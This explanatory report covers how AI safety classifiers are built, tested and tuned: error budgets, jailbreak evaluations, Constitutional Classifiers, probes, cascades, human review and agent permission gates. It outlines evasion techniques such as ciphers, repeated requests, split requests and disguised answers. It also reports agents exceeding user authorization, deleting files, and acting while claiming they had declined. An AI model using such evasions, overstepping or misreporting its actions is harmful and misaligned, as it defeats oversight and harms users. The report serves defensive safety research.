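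In the earlier example with means 3 apart, suppose many teams each collected 100 harmful requests at random and set the threshold so that the classifier missed none of them. For eight out of ten teams, the same classifier would block between 16% and 53% of harmless requests. Dropping the hardest case from a typical corpus would cut false blocks from about 31% to 20%, so a team has a lot to gain from arguing that the case doesn't belong there.

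A labelling error can do more damage than bad luck. Suppose someone mislabels one ordinary harmless request as harmful, and the classifier gives it the average harmless score of 0. The threshold then has to fall to 0 to catch it, and at that threshold the classifier blocks half of all harmless requests.

| Corpus of 100 cases labelled harmful | False blocks, harmful scores N(3,1) | False blocks, harmful scores N(5,1) |
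|---|---|---|
| All labels correct | 31% | 0.6% |
| One harmless case that scores 0 | 50% | 50% |
| One harmless case that scores −1 | 84% | 84% |

The mislabelled request raises the better classifier's false-block rate more. That classifier correctly scores the request much lower than any harmful one, so its blocking threshold has to drop further to reach zero false allows. If the target had permitted one miss in 100, the classifier's false-block rate would have stayed at about 0.6%.

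Adding cases tightens the bound on misses but also adds labelling errors. If 1% of the cases labelled harmful are really harmless, a corpus of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one mislabelled case. A corpus of 1,000 would have about ten, and to score zero false allows the classifier would have to block even the lowest-scoring of them, which would typically mean blocking 94% of harmless requests. With correct labels, the better classifier would block about 4%.

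Some cases have no clearly correct label. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Developing an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) is high-risk dual use. Security testers do it every day, and whether it is legitimate depends on who is asking and who authorized the work. If the corpus labels such a request harmful, a classifier that sees only the text must also block a tester who sends the same words in order to score zero false allows.

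Labels can also go out of date. Anthropic treats finding a software flaw as high-risk if other widely available models couldn't find it, and low-risk if they could. It gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw that became public in December 2021. A technique that got a model to find Log4Shell would have been dangerous then, but it would not help an attacker now, because every scanner detects the flaw. A corpus that still labelled a request to find it as harmful would keep the threshold low for no benefit.

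### Attackers don't sample at random

The rule of three applies to future requests only if the test cases are like a random sample of them. Kaur shows that without some such link between the test cases and future requests, zero false allows in testing puts no limit on the failure rate in use, because the failures could all be of a kind that is very rare in the test and very common afterwards.

Suppose a classifier misses every harmful request written in a certain cipher and no others. If its test corpus is drawn at random from a pool of harmful requests, and 1 in 10,000 of those uses the cipher, a corpus of 3,000 has a 74% chance of containing none of them. The classifier's miss rate across the pool is 0.01%, well within the 0.1% bound. But an attacker who discovers the cipher can use it for every request, and the classifier will miss them all.

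Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries from chatbot users. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Because those queries came from ordinary use, the comparison doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

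Attackers can also repeat a request. If a system lets a request through on 5% of attempts, a test that sends it once will probably record a block, but a user who sends it 20 times has a 64% chance of getting an answer. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) found that repeating unchanged requests could produce harmful answers after an initial refusal. The measured success rate was 100% when the scoring checked only for refusal phrases, and 50% when another model judged the content of the answers.

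A more realistic test lets skilled people or programs adapt their attempts to how the system responds. Kaur counts a whole series of these attempts as a single trial, however many messages it includes, because each attempt depends on the last. By that rule, the roughly 100,000 attempts in Anthropic's public bug bounty count as far fewer than 100,000 trials.

One failed campaign can still be strong evidence of safety. Suppose a campaign would break 90% of unsafe systems and only 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. By Kaur's calculation, a fixed test would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence about a harm rate of 0.1%. But testers have to try the same methods on a system they know to be unsafe to estimate how often the campaign breaks such systems, and developers rarely report this check.

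### The published zero for Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's card for Fable 5 reports that an outside partner tested the launch version of the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The partner used harmful single-turn requests, each answerable in one reply, about planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defenses. Fable 5 complied with 0% of them, both with and without 30 public jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model past its safeguards. The partner found Fable 5's safeguards more robust than those of any other model it tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

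Anthropic didn't publish the partner's name or the number of requests in the card or its launch announcement. Without the number of requests, outsiders can't calculate an upper bound on the miss rate. Zero false allows in 50 requests would be consistent with a miss rate of up to 5.8%, while zero in 5,000 would lower that bound to 0.06%.

Counting every combination of request and jailbreak wouldn't solve the problem. If the partner had tried 50 requests alone and with each of the 30 jailbreaks, it would have made 1,550 attempts, and the rule of three would give a bound of 0.2%. But the test would still cover only 50 requests and 30 jailbreaks. Even if the 30 were a random sample of all jailbreaks, zero successes would be consistent with up to 9.5% of all jailbreaks working. Public jailbreaks are probably easier to stop than a random sample, because developers can train against them. Anthropic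 trained its cyber classifiers on imitations of the kinds of jailbreak that concerned it most.

The published result also does not include a false-block rate, and a system that refused every cybersecurity question would have scored zero too. Anthropic does not explain how the partner decided whether an answer complied. On most interfaces, Opus 4.8 answers the requests that Fable 5's classifiers flag, and it is unclear whether those answers counted.

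Anthropic gives more detail in the same card about ExploitBench, a test that asks a model to build exploits for 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, which gives an upper bound of about 1.9% on the share they miss. That bound is too optimistic because the 410 attempts appear to be ten runs on each flaw, so they are not independent. The safeguards took an average of 27 turns to flag an attempt, so the model may have done some of the work before then.

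Missing counts are common across the industry. Kaur reviewed nine public disclosures about leading models and found only one harm rate with exact numbers of both failures and cases. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concludes that outsiders can't reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results, and often can't reproduce other developers' results either.

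The strongest evidence against reading the partner's score of zero broadly is the UK AI Security Institute's test of the same launch safeguards. Within a few hours, the institute's staff developed a jailbreak that got answers to single-turn questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. The two results are compatible because the partner used public techniques and the institute developed its own. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) found a similar difference for Fable 5 on cybersecurity requests, with no confirmed successes for fixed techniques and five for automated methods that adapted to the model's replies.

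The partner's result therefore suggests only that someone who copied a well-known jailbreak would probably have failed to get a harmful answer from Fable 5 at launch. It provides little evidence about attackers who can develop new techniques. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, instead reports that the company's safeguard tests found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. The strength of that claim depends mainly on how hard the testers searched.

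## How are classifiers built to keep both kinds of error low?

To reduce both false allows and false blocks, developers need a classifier that better separates harmful requests from harmless ones and uses little enough compute to run on all traffic. The best documented attempt is Anthropic's series of Constitutional Classifiers, which guard its Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first generation, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described its successor.

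Both teams concentrated on universal jailbreaks, single methods that get detailed answers to most harmful questions in a field. Building a weapon takes many steps, and a non-expert can't check whether an answer is right, so someone who gets only an occasional answer is much less dangerous than someone who can reliably get nearly all of them.

### Training from a written constitution

The constitution lists, in ordinary language, which kinds of content the classifier should block and which it should allow. In an example from Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not.

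Sharma and colleagues used a version of Claude without safety training to generate requests and answers for every category on the list, and removed any refusals. They made more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Then they trained language models on all these examples and on ordinary harmless conversations. If a new threat appears, the team can edit the constitution and generate new training data without collecting examples by hand.

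The list of permitted content for the chemical weapons classifier covers harmless chemistry, harmless topics outside chemistry, and harmful topics that this classifier isn't meant to stop, such as counterfeiting. Adding training examples from this list improved the classifier's robustness to attacks by over 40%. Harmless examples help to catch attacks because Sharma and colleagues set thresholds using harmless requests. If a classifier gives ordinary chemistry questions high scores, its makers have to raise the threshold to avoid blocking them, and more attacks then score below it.

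The starting model matters for a similar reason. Classifiers built from a base model, which has had no safety training, did better than those built from a finished assistant. This is probably because a finished assistant may already treat all discussion of explosives as harmful, while the constitution distinguishes harmful discussion from harmless discussion.

The first generation paired an input classifier with an output classifier. The output classifier scored the answer at every token (a word or part of a word) as the model wrote it, and stopped the answer once the score passed the threshold. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, 117 revealed harmful information before the classifier stopped them.

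### From 44% refusals to 0.38%

The team first built a prototype that put robustness ahead of everything else. It refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Almost all of that traffic is presumably harmless, so almost all of those refusals must have been false blocks. In a bug bounty program with prizes of up to $15,000, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get the prototype to answer ten forbidden questions, and none found a universal jailbreak.

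An improved version for the same weapons refused only about 1.74% of traffic and stopped more of the attacks in a sample from the bug bounty. Raising the threshold alone would have let more attacks through, so the classifier itself must have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The main changes were a longer list of permitted content, more training data and more ways of varying it. The comparison somewhat favors the improved version, because the participants had designed their attacks against the prototype.

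The paper's best-known figure, a 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals, comes from a narrower classifier that covers only chemical weapons. In the sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, that increase amounts to only 19 conversations, and Anthropic notes that it was not statistically significant. The classifier cut the success rate of synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

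The false-block rate is much higher than the average for people who ask about chemistry. The classifiers blocked an extra 3.4% of real chat conversations about chemistry. They blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% of those in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Larger classifiers generally blocked fewer of these questions at the same level of robustness, but they cost more to run.

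Anthropic then invited the public to attack a system of this kind for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people had done so by the end of the week, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

### Judging the answer together with the request

Further testing of the first generation revealed two general weaknesses. Attackers could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces and have the model put them back together. They could also get the model to disguise its answer, so a classifier that saw only the answer did not flag it.

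Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with one "exchange classifier", which reads the answer in the context of the request while the model is still writing. People attacking the older design found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. With the exchange classifier, they found 2 in 226,000, less than half as many per attempt. The new design used 50% more compute because a larger model had to read the answers.

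These disguises also hurt attackers, because they make the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly when asked normally, but only 49% and 32.3% under two attacks of this type. Because the drop varies so much, Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that reduce accuracy less.

### Why the first stage of a cascade can flag freely

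To cut the cost, the team used a cascade. A small classifier reads every exchange, and a larger, more accurate one reads only those the small one flags, like the quick and slow checks in Claude Code. The system refuses an exchange only if the larger classifier also finds it harmful. When the small classifier wrongly flags a harmless request, Anthropic pays for a second check, but the user still gets an answer if the larger classifier finds the request harmless.

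The larger classifier never receives the attacks that the small one misses. If the small classifier misses 1% of attacks and the larger one misses 5% of those it receives, the cascade misses 5.95%. The small classifier therefore needs a very low false-allow rate, but it can have a high false-block rate. Cunningham and colleagues set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks collected in internal testing. They set the larger classifier's threshold to limit how many ordinary conversations it flagged.

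The small classifier costs about a third as much to run as the larger one and passes on about 10% of traffic. On average, the cascade therefore costs about 43% (1/3 + 1/10) as much as running the larger classifier on everything. More efficient models and software helped reduce the total to less than a fifth of the exchange classifier's cost. OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage screens for sensitive topics instead of attacks.

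### Linear probes

The small classifier used about 77% of the cascade's compute because it had to process every input. The team next replaced it with something that needed almost no compute.

A language model computes many internal numbers, called activations, for each token it processes. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a single score, called a logit, which is higher when the text looks more harmful. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little work. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng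 and colleagues, found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model.

A probe like this is hard to train because each label covers a whole exchange, while the probe must give a score at every token. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless paragraphs, and ordinary training would penalize the probe for correctly giving those paragraphs low scores. The team made two changes to address this.

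The first was to smooth the probe's scores. During training, the score at each position is averaged over 16 tokens, so one odd token can't set off an alarm. In use, a running average serves the same purpose with less memory.

The second was a weighted loss. The loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce, and here the penalty at each position t has the weight

w_t = e^(z_t/τ) / Σ e^(z_s/τ),

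where z_t is the smoothed score at that position, the sum runs over all positions s in the exchange, and τ controls how strongly the highest scores dominate. The team used τ = 1.

Suppose a harmful exchange has 90 positions that score −4, followed by 10 that score +3. The first 90 together get less than 1% of the weight, so training hardly penalizes their low scores. If a harmless exchange has 99 positions that score −4 and one that scores +3, that one confident false alarm gets about 92% of the weight, so training penalizes it heavily. This weighting suits a system that checks an answer as the model writes it, because one flag is enough to stop the rest.

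The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards. About 1.4% of these attacks succeeded, almost as few as with a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Removing either smoothing or the weighted loss made the results worse, and removing both made them worse still. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

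The probe and the separate classifier tend to make different mistakes, so combining them works better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier. The final score for those exchanges is

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

Suppose the system refuses anything with a final score above 0, and the probe scores an exchange at +2. If the classifier's score is −4, the final score is −0.7 and the user gets an answer. If the classifier's score is only −2, the final score is +0.2 and the system refuses.

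Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI also found, in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), that the two kinds of classifier have different strengths. They built a more complex probe to detect cyberattacks, using a version of the same weighted loss. In long agent sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a language model reading the text, caught 72.7%. But on isolated requests, Kimi K3 and two other language models outperformed the probe when the limit on false blocks was strict.

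Probes can fail on text unlike their training data. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting cyberattack requests. The team trained most of these probes only on short prompts. A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts, because the harmless text diluted the signal. A probe that took the highest point of a running average, as in Anthropic's earlier study, missed only 1.7% of them but flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts. The design Google's team selected missed 3% and flagged 1.2%. A probe is also tied to one version of a model, as *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) points out, so developers need to recheck it after every update.

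### Fixing the false-block side first

To compare their designs fairly, Cunningham and colleagues set thresholds so that each classifier flagged 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. In the cascade, the 0.1% applied to the larger classifier on its own. They then measured how well each design resisted attack.

The team set its limit on false blocks first, the reverse of starting with a zero-false-allow target. Sharma and colleagues had done much the same in 2025. They tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits on false blocks: at most 0.5 points extra on longer WildChat conversations, at most 5% on single WildChat requests, and at most 5 points extra on OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look harmful.

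A limit on flags is much easier to check than a limit on misses. The team can run the classifier on ordinary conversations and count the flags, without labelling anything. Since nearly all the conversations are harmless, the flag rate is effectively a ceiling on the false-block rate. A threshold set by a flag limit also doesn't depend on the hardest attack in a test corpus.

The weakness of a flag limit is that it doesn't limit misses. In the earlier example with means 3 apart, a classifier limited to 0.1% false blocks would allow 53.6% of harmful requests. A classifier that allows everything would also meet the limit, so the limit is useful only alongside a demanding robustness test. By contrast, Anthropic later deliberately set the classifiers for Claude Fable 5 to flag many requests that were probably harmless.

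Kramár and colleagues at Google instead set their thresholds by weighting the two error rates, with a weight of 50 on the false-block rate for ordinary traffic and 5 on the miss rate. Because these weights apply to rates and attacks are rare, one missed attack still counts for more than one false block. If 1 request in 1,000 is an attack, it counts for about 100 times as much.

The team gave false blocks of harmless cybersecurity questions a weight of only 2 in its overall measure of error, because it considered occasional mistakes there acceptable. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts and 6.7% of short harmless security questions. It missed 8.6% of short, direct attacks and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. The team could reduce the overall error by having a full language model handle the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain, although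 the estimates are imprecise.

A limit on false flags can also apply to whole sessions instead of single exchanges. Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds so that at most 1% or 5% of harmless sessions contained any flag, because one false flag can interrupt an agent's whole task. Even a classifier that wrongly flagged only 0.05% of exchanges would interrupt about 5% of sessions with 100 exchanges, if its errors were independent.

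The same threshold can also produce a very different flag rate on new traffic. At its 5% setting, Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged 5.4% of harmless sessions in their main test but 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions from another source.

### What the new designs achieved

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if, for more than five of eight forbidden questions, it got an answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The intervals in the table are calculated from their counts, assuming that attempts are independent.

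| System | Compute cost (last generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts (95% interval) | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 (0.010–0.032) | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 (0.001–0.032) | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 (0.003–0.021) | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 (0.0001–0.028) | 0.050% |

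The clearest result is that the final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the exchange classifier. The probe uses almost no compute and passes only 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, so the compute per exchange falls from about 43% of a full check to about 5.5%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the whole system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

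The final system refused 0.05% of production traffic. If the probe had refused every exchange it flagged instead of escalating it, users would have seen about 110 times as many refusals. The 0.05% includes correct refusals, so the false-block rate is somewhat lower. The cascade refused only 0.036%, so the last step saved a lot of compute but didn't reduce refusals.

The evidence on robustness is weaker because the counts are small. If the final system and the last generation were equally vulnerable, a gap at least this large in the final system's favor would occur by chance about 15% of the time. For the three newer systems combined, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, that probability is about 4%. This is reasonable evidence that the newer designs are more robust than the old one, but there is little evidence about which of the three is best.

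### Why the older system has two refusal rates

The first generation's refusal rate is 0.38% in the 2025 paper and 0.073% in the 2026 paper. The figures come from different measurements of different systems.

| | 0.38% | 0.073% |
|---|---|---|
| What the team tested | The original chemical weapons classifiers | A new implementation of the two-classifier design |
| Harms covered | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
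| Model guarded | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| How the team set thresholds | Three limits of 0.5% to 5% | 0.1% of WildChat |
| What the figure measures | Increase in refusals on 5,000 conversations | Refusals in the first week of production |

The much tighter limit on flags probably explains most of the difference. The apparent size of the improvement depends heavily on the baseline. Anthropic describes the new system's 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but the drop from the new implementation's 0.073% is about 32%.

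### Red-team effort as a measure

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and made about 198,000 attempts to jailbreak it. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find, and no jailbreak produced answers to all eight questions with even half the detail an unguarded model gives.

Neither hours nor attempts directly measure how thoroughly people searched for weaknesses. These figures work out at about 114 attempts an hour, so many attempts were probably small variations on one idea, and the intervals in the table are therefore likely to be too narrow. The researchers also only estimated the hours, by counting the short blocks of time in which each participant was active. For the 2025 prototype, the same approach gave a mean of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

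Anthropic also changed the tests for the cascade and the final system, raising the top reward to $35,000, replacing half of the questions, and giving participants sample questions with the grading criteria. These changes probably made the later systems easier to attack, so their low vulnerability rates are somewhat more impressive.

The participants' skill may matter more than the number of hours they spend. Nobody in the bounty program found a jailbreak that got past the cascade and drew out answers to every question as detailed as an unguarded model's. Experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, but they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

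Some failures happen even when the classifier judges the content correctly. One report on the 2025 prototype appeared to show a universal jailbreak, but the classifier had flagged the content, and a software error had let the model send up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

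## What happens to requests the classifier cannot decide?

Some requests look too risky for a classifier to allow but are probably harmless. A company can handle them in several ways, which differ in who bears the burden and whether they count against the error budget.

| What happens to the request | Who bears most of the cost | Does it count towards a cap on abstentions? |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The user, who gets no answer | Only if the makers count refusals as abstentions |
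| A question to the user | The user, who has to read it and decide | Yes, if the makers log it |
| Review by a person | The company, which pays the reviewer, and the user, who waits | Yes |
| A partial or safer answer | The user, who gets less detail | Usually not, because the system records an answer |
| An answer from a weaker model | The user, who gets a worse answer | Only if the cap covers every flagged request |

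Two companies with the same classifier and threshold could therefore report very different abstention rates. Logging abstentions separately is a first step towards comparable figures. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a record format that distinguishes a deliberate abstention from a timeout or a failure.

Asking the user a question helps when the system is unsure what the user wants, but not when the user may be an attacker, who will give whatever reply gets the request answered. Questions are therefore more useful for checking an agent's actions than for screening requests about weapons.

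Companies also have a stronger reason to cap human review than the other options, because their accounts include reviewers' wages but little of users' lost time.

### Partial answers

OpenAI trains its models to give partial answers, which it calls "safe completions". *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method, which OpenAI first used for GPT-5. The model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. The model handles the uncertain request itself, without a separate classifier.

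In training, each answer gets a helpfulness score and a safety score, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product. Suppose a detailed answer to a risky question scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, while a general answer scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0.18 and 0.6, so training favors the general answer. A good explanation or a safe alternative can also earn helpfulness points, so training rewards the model for doing more than refusing.

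Yuan and colleagues compared two models that differed only in their safety training. On requests with unclear intent, the model trained on safe completions was safer than the one trained to refuse. On openly malicious requests, the two were similarly safe overall, but its safe answers scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Its failures also tended to be less serious. In a separate test on biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% for the older o3, although those two models differ in many other ways.

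A budget that only counts false allows does not reward this improvement, because a slightly too specific answer counts the same as a full recipe. Yuan and colleagues graded each reply separately, so their results don't show how much someone could learn by collecting many partial answers.

Developers can also make refusals more useful to users without changing which requests the model refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026) does this by adding explanations and constructive alternatives to the refusals.

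### Where abstention caps come from

Staffing limits how many requests people can review. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful, and its classifier refers 0.5% of them, or 50,000 a day, to human reviewers. If each reviewer can handle 200 a day, which allows 2.4 minutes per request over eight hours, the company needs 250 reviewers on duty. Even if the classifier refers every harmful request, only 1 referral in 500 is harmful, so each reviewer sees a harmful request about once every two and a half working days.

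If the classifier referred 5% of requests for review, the company would need 2,500 reviewers, and only 1 in 5,000 referred requests would be harmful. Even a seemingly low referral rate can therefore be too expensive for a large service.

Reviews also take time. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) models a platform that decides which posts to remove and which to send to human reviewers, and includes the harm done while posts wait in a congested queue. In the example above, if referrals rose by 10% and staffing stayed the same, the backlog would grow by 5,000 a day, and after ten days each new request would wait a day. A social media post can wait for review, but a day's delay is nearly the same as a refusal for someone using a chatbot.

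A review team can correct only the errors sent to it. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models as content moderators on equal numbers of harmful and harmless items. Sending people the half of the items that each model was least confident about cut the average error rate on the rest from 26% to 15%. But OLMo-2 still got about 25% of the remaining items wrong because it was confident about many of its mistakes. Reviewing half of all items would also cost far more than a large service could afford.

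### What rare harm does to reviewers' attention

People often miss things they rarely see. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed it 7% of the time when it appeared in half of the images, and 30% of the time when it appeared in 1% of them. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too, and researchers have found it hard to reduce.

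In the staffing example, only 0.2% of referrals are harmful. If reviewers missed 30% of the harmful ones, 30 harmful requests a day would get through, even though the classifier let none through. A limit on the classifier's false allows therefore doesn't limit the false allows of the whole system.

Judging a written request differs from searching an image, so the 30% is only a rough guide. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence that people mostly become less willing to report a rare target, rather than less able to recognize it. In several of the studies it cites, this happened only when people learned after each case whether they had been right. Feedback that emphasizes misses can make people more willing to report the target. A company could give reviewers this kind of feedback by mixing known harmful cases into the queue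 and telling them which ones they missed.

Hospitals have dealt with frequent false alarms for years. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians who received more than a million automated reminders. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per patient visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients they saw made no clear difference, and their response to new reminders didn't decline over the following months. These findings are correlational, but they suggest that removing uninformative alerts would help more than reducing overall workload.

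A high override rate doesn't by itself prove that reviewers have stopped paying attention. If 499 out of 500 referrals are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8% of them. But overriding can become a habit, and *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that clinicians then overlook true alerts as well.

If reviewers' attention does decline with each review, referring more cases can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions proposed by coding agents, 83 of which were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. To refer all of these, the classifier had to refer almost every harmless action too. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes on the first 50 cases, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further case, down to a minimum of 20%. Referring all 125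 actions let 39% of the dangerous ones through, while referring the riskiest 72% of actions let 22% through.

This result depends on the assumed fatigue curve, which Turan did not fit to data from real people. Ancker and colleagues found that workload made no clear difference, which is some evidence against such a curve over months of work. But an experiment with coding agents found a clear decline over a single session.

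### Agents that need permission to act

A coding agent that needs permission, for example, can run a command, refuse to run it, or ask the user. Many products ask often, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that both Anthropic and Perplexity named approval fatigue as a core weakness of this approach. Microsoft argued for asking people only about actions that are uncertain or have a large impact.

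*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information, often because it showed a command without explaining what the command would do to the files.

Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code replaces most of these prompts with a two-stage classifier. Claude can read files, and edit files inside the project, without a check. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user. Anthropic reports that the classifier misses 17% of overstepping actions and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 8% and 30%.

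In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Asking the user would settle many of these cases, because only the user knows what they meant.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on tasks with deliberately ambiguous instructions. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized and wrongly blocked about 20% of the authorized actions. Some of the missed actions never reached the classifier, because auto mode doesn't check edits inside the project. These tasks are much harder than ordinary use, but they contain the uncertain cases that a third answer is meant to handle.

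Asking users for permission only helps if they read the prompt. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, but the gap between the testers and auto mode is still very large.

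If the classifier had referred dangerous commands to users as ordinary prompts instead of blocking them, about 85% of the dangerous commands it caught would have run, since testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that auto mode blocked. Users might look more carefully at a prompt that carried a warning. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject plans for many reasons besides danger, but the difference suggests that they engage more with a few important decisions than with many small ones.

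### Testing whether agents know when to stop

Agents can also decide for themselves when to ask or refuse. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated software environments. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so that the agent should go ahead with one but stop on the other, for example because the instructions contradict each other or a tool has failed. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always refuses or always acts scores zero.

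The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of pairs. On average, models succeeded on 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should stop. They were no more careful when a task would change something, such as sending an email, than when it only asked for a report. In 2.6% of the runs where the model should have stopped, it took the action and then told the user it had declined. Developers have since released stronger models, but among these 17, the models that were better at completing tasks were not reliably better at stopping.

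Each pair counts both errors equally, so the overall score can hide a difference that matters for an asymmetric budget. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4% of pairs, almost the same as Gemini, but it stopped correctly more often than Gemini (79% against 65.4%) and acted correctly less often (76.5% against 90.5%). If 1 task in 20 calls for stopping, Opus is the better choice only if a wrongful action is more than about 20 times as bad as an unnecessary stop.

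The benchmark also accepts a refusal or a clarifying question as a correct way to stop. These inconvenience the user differently, so a company choosing between agents would need to count them separately.

### Cheaper abstentions should be more frequent

Under the cost rule, the threshold for allowing a request is C_AB / C_FA, so halving the cost of an abstention (C_AB) halves the threshold. We should therefore expect a system with a mild fallback to use it more often than a similar system without one would refuse.

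In ordinary content moderation, human reviews are expensive compared with errors. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) sets the cost of a review at about 64% of the cost of an undetected mistake, based on reviewers' wages and lost customers. In its tests, the best policy was to refer a verdict to a human only when it had less than about a 50% chance of being correct. When a mistake could be catastrophic, even a tiny chance of one is enough to justify a referral.

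The table applies the cost rule to the better classifier from the earlier examples, whose scores for harmful requests are centered on 5. It assumes that 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, as in the staffing example, and that a false allow is as bad as a million false blocks.

| Cost of an abstention (false block = 1) | Harmless requests affected | Harmful requests allowed | Cost to users per 10,000 harmless requests |
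|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (as bad as a refusal) | 2.1% | 0.15% | 207 |
| 0.2 | 4.3% | 0.05% | 86 |
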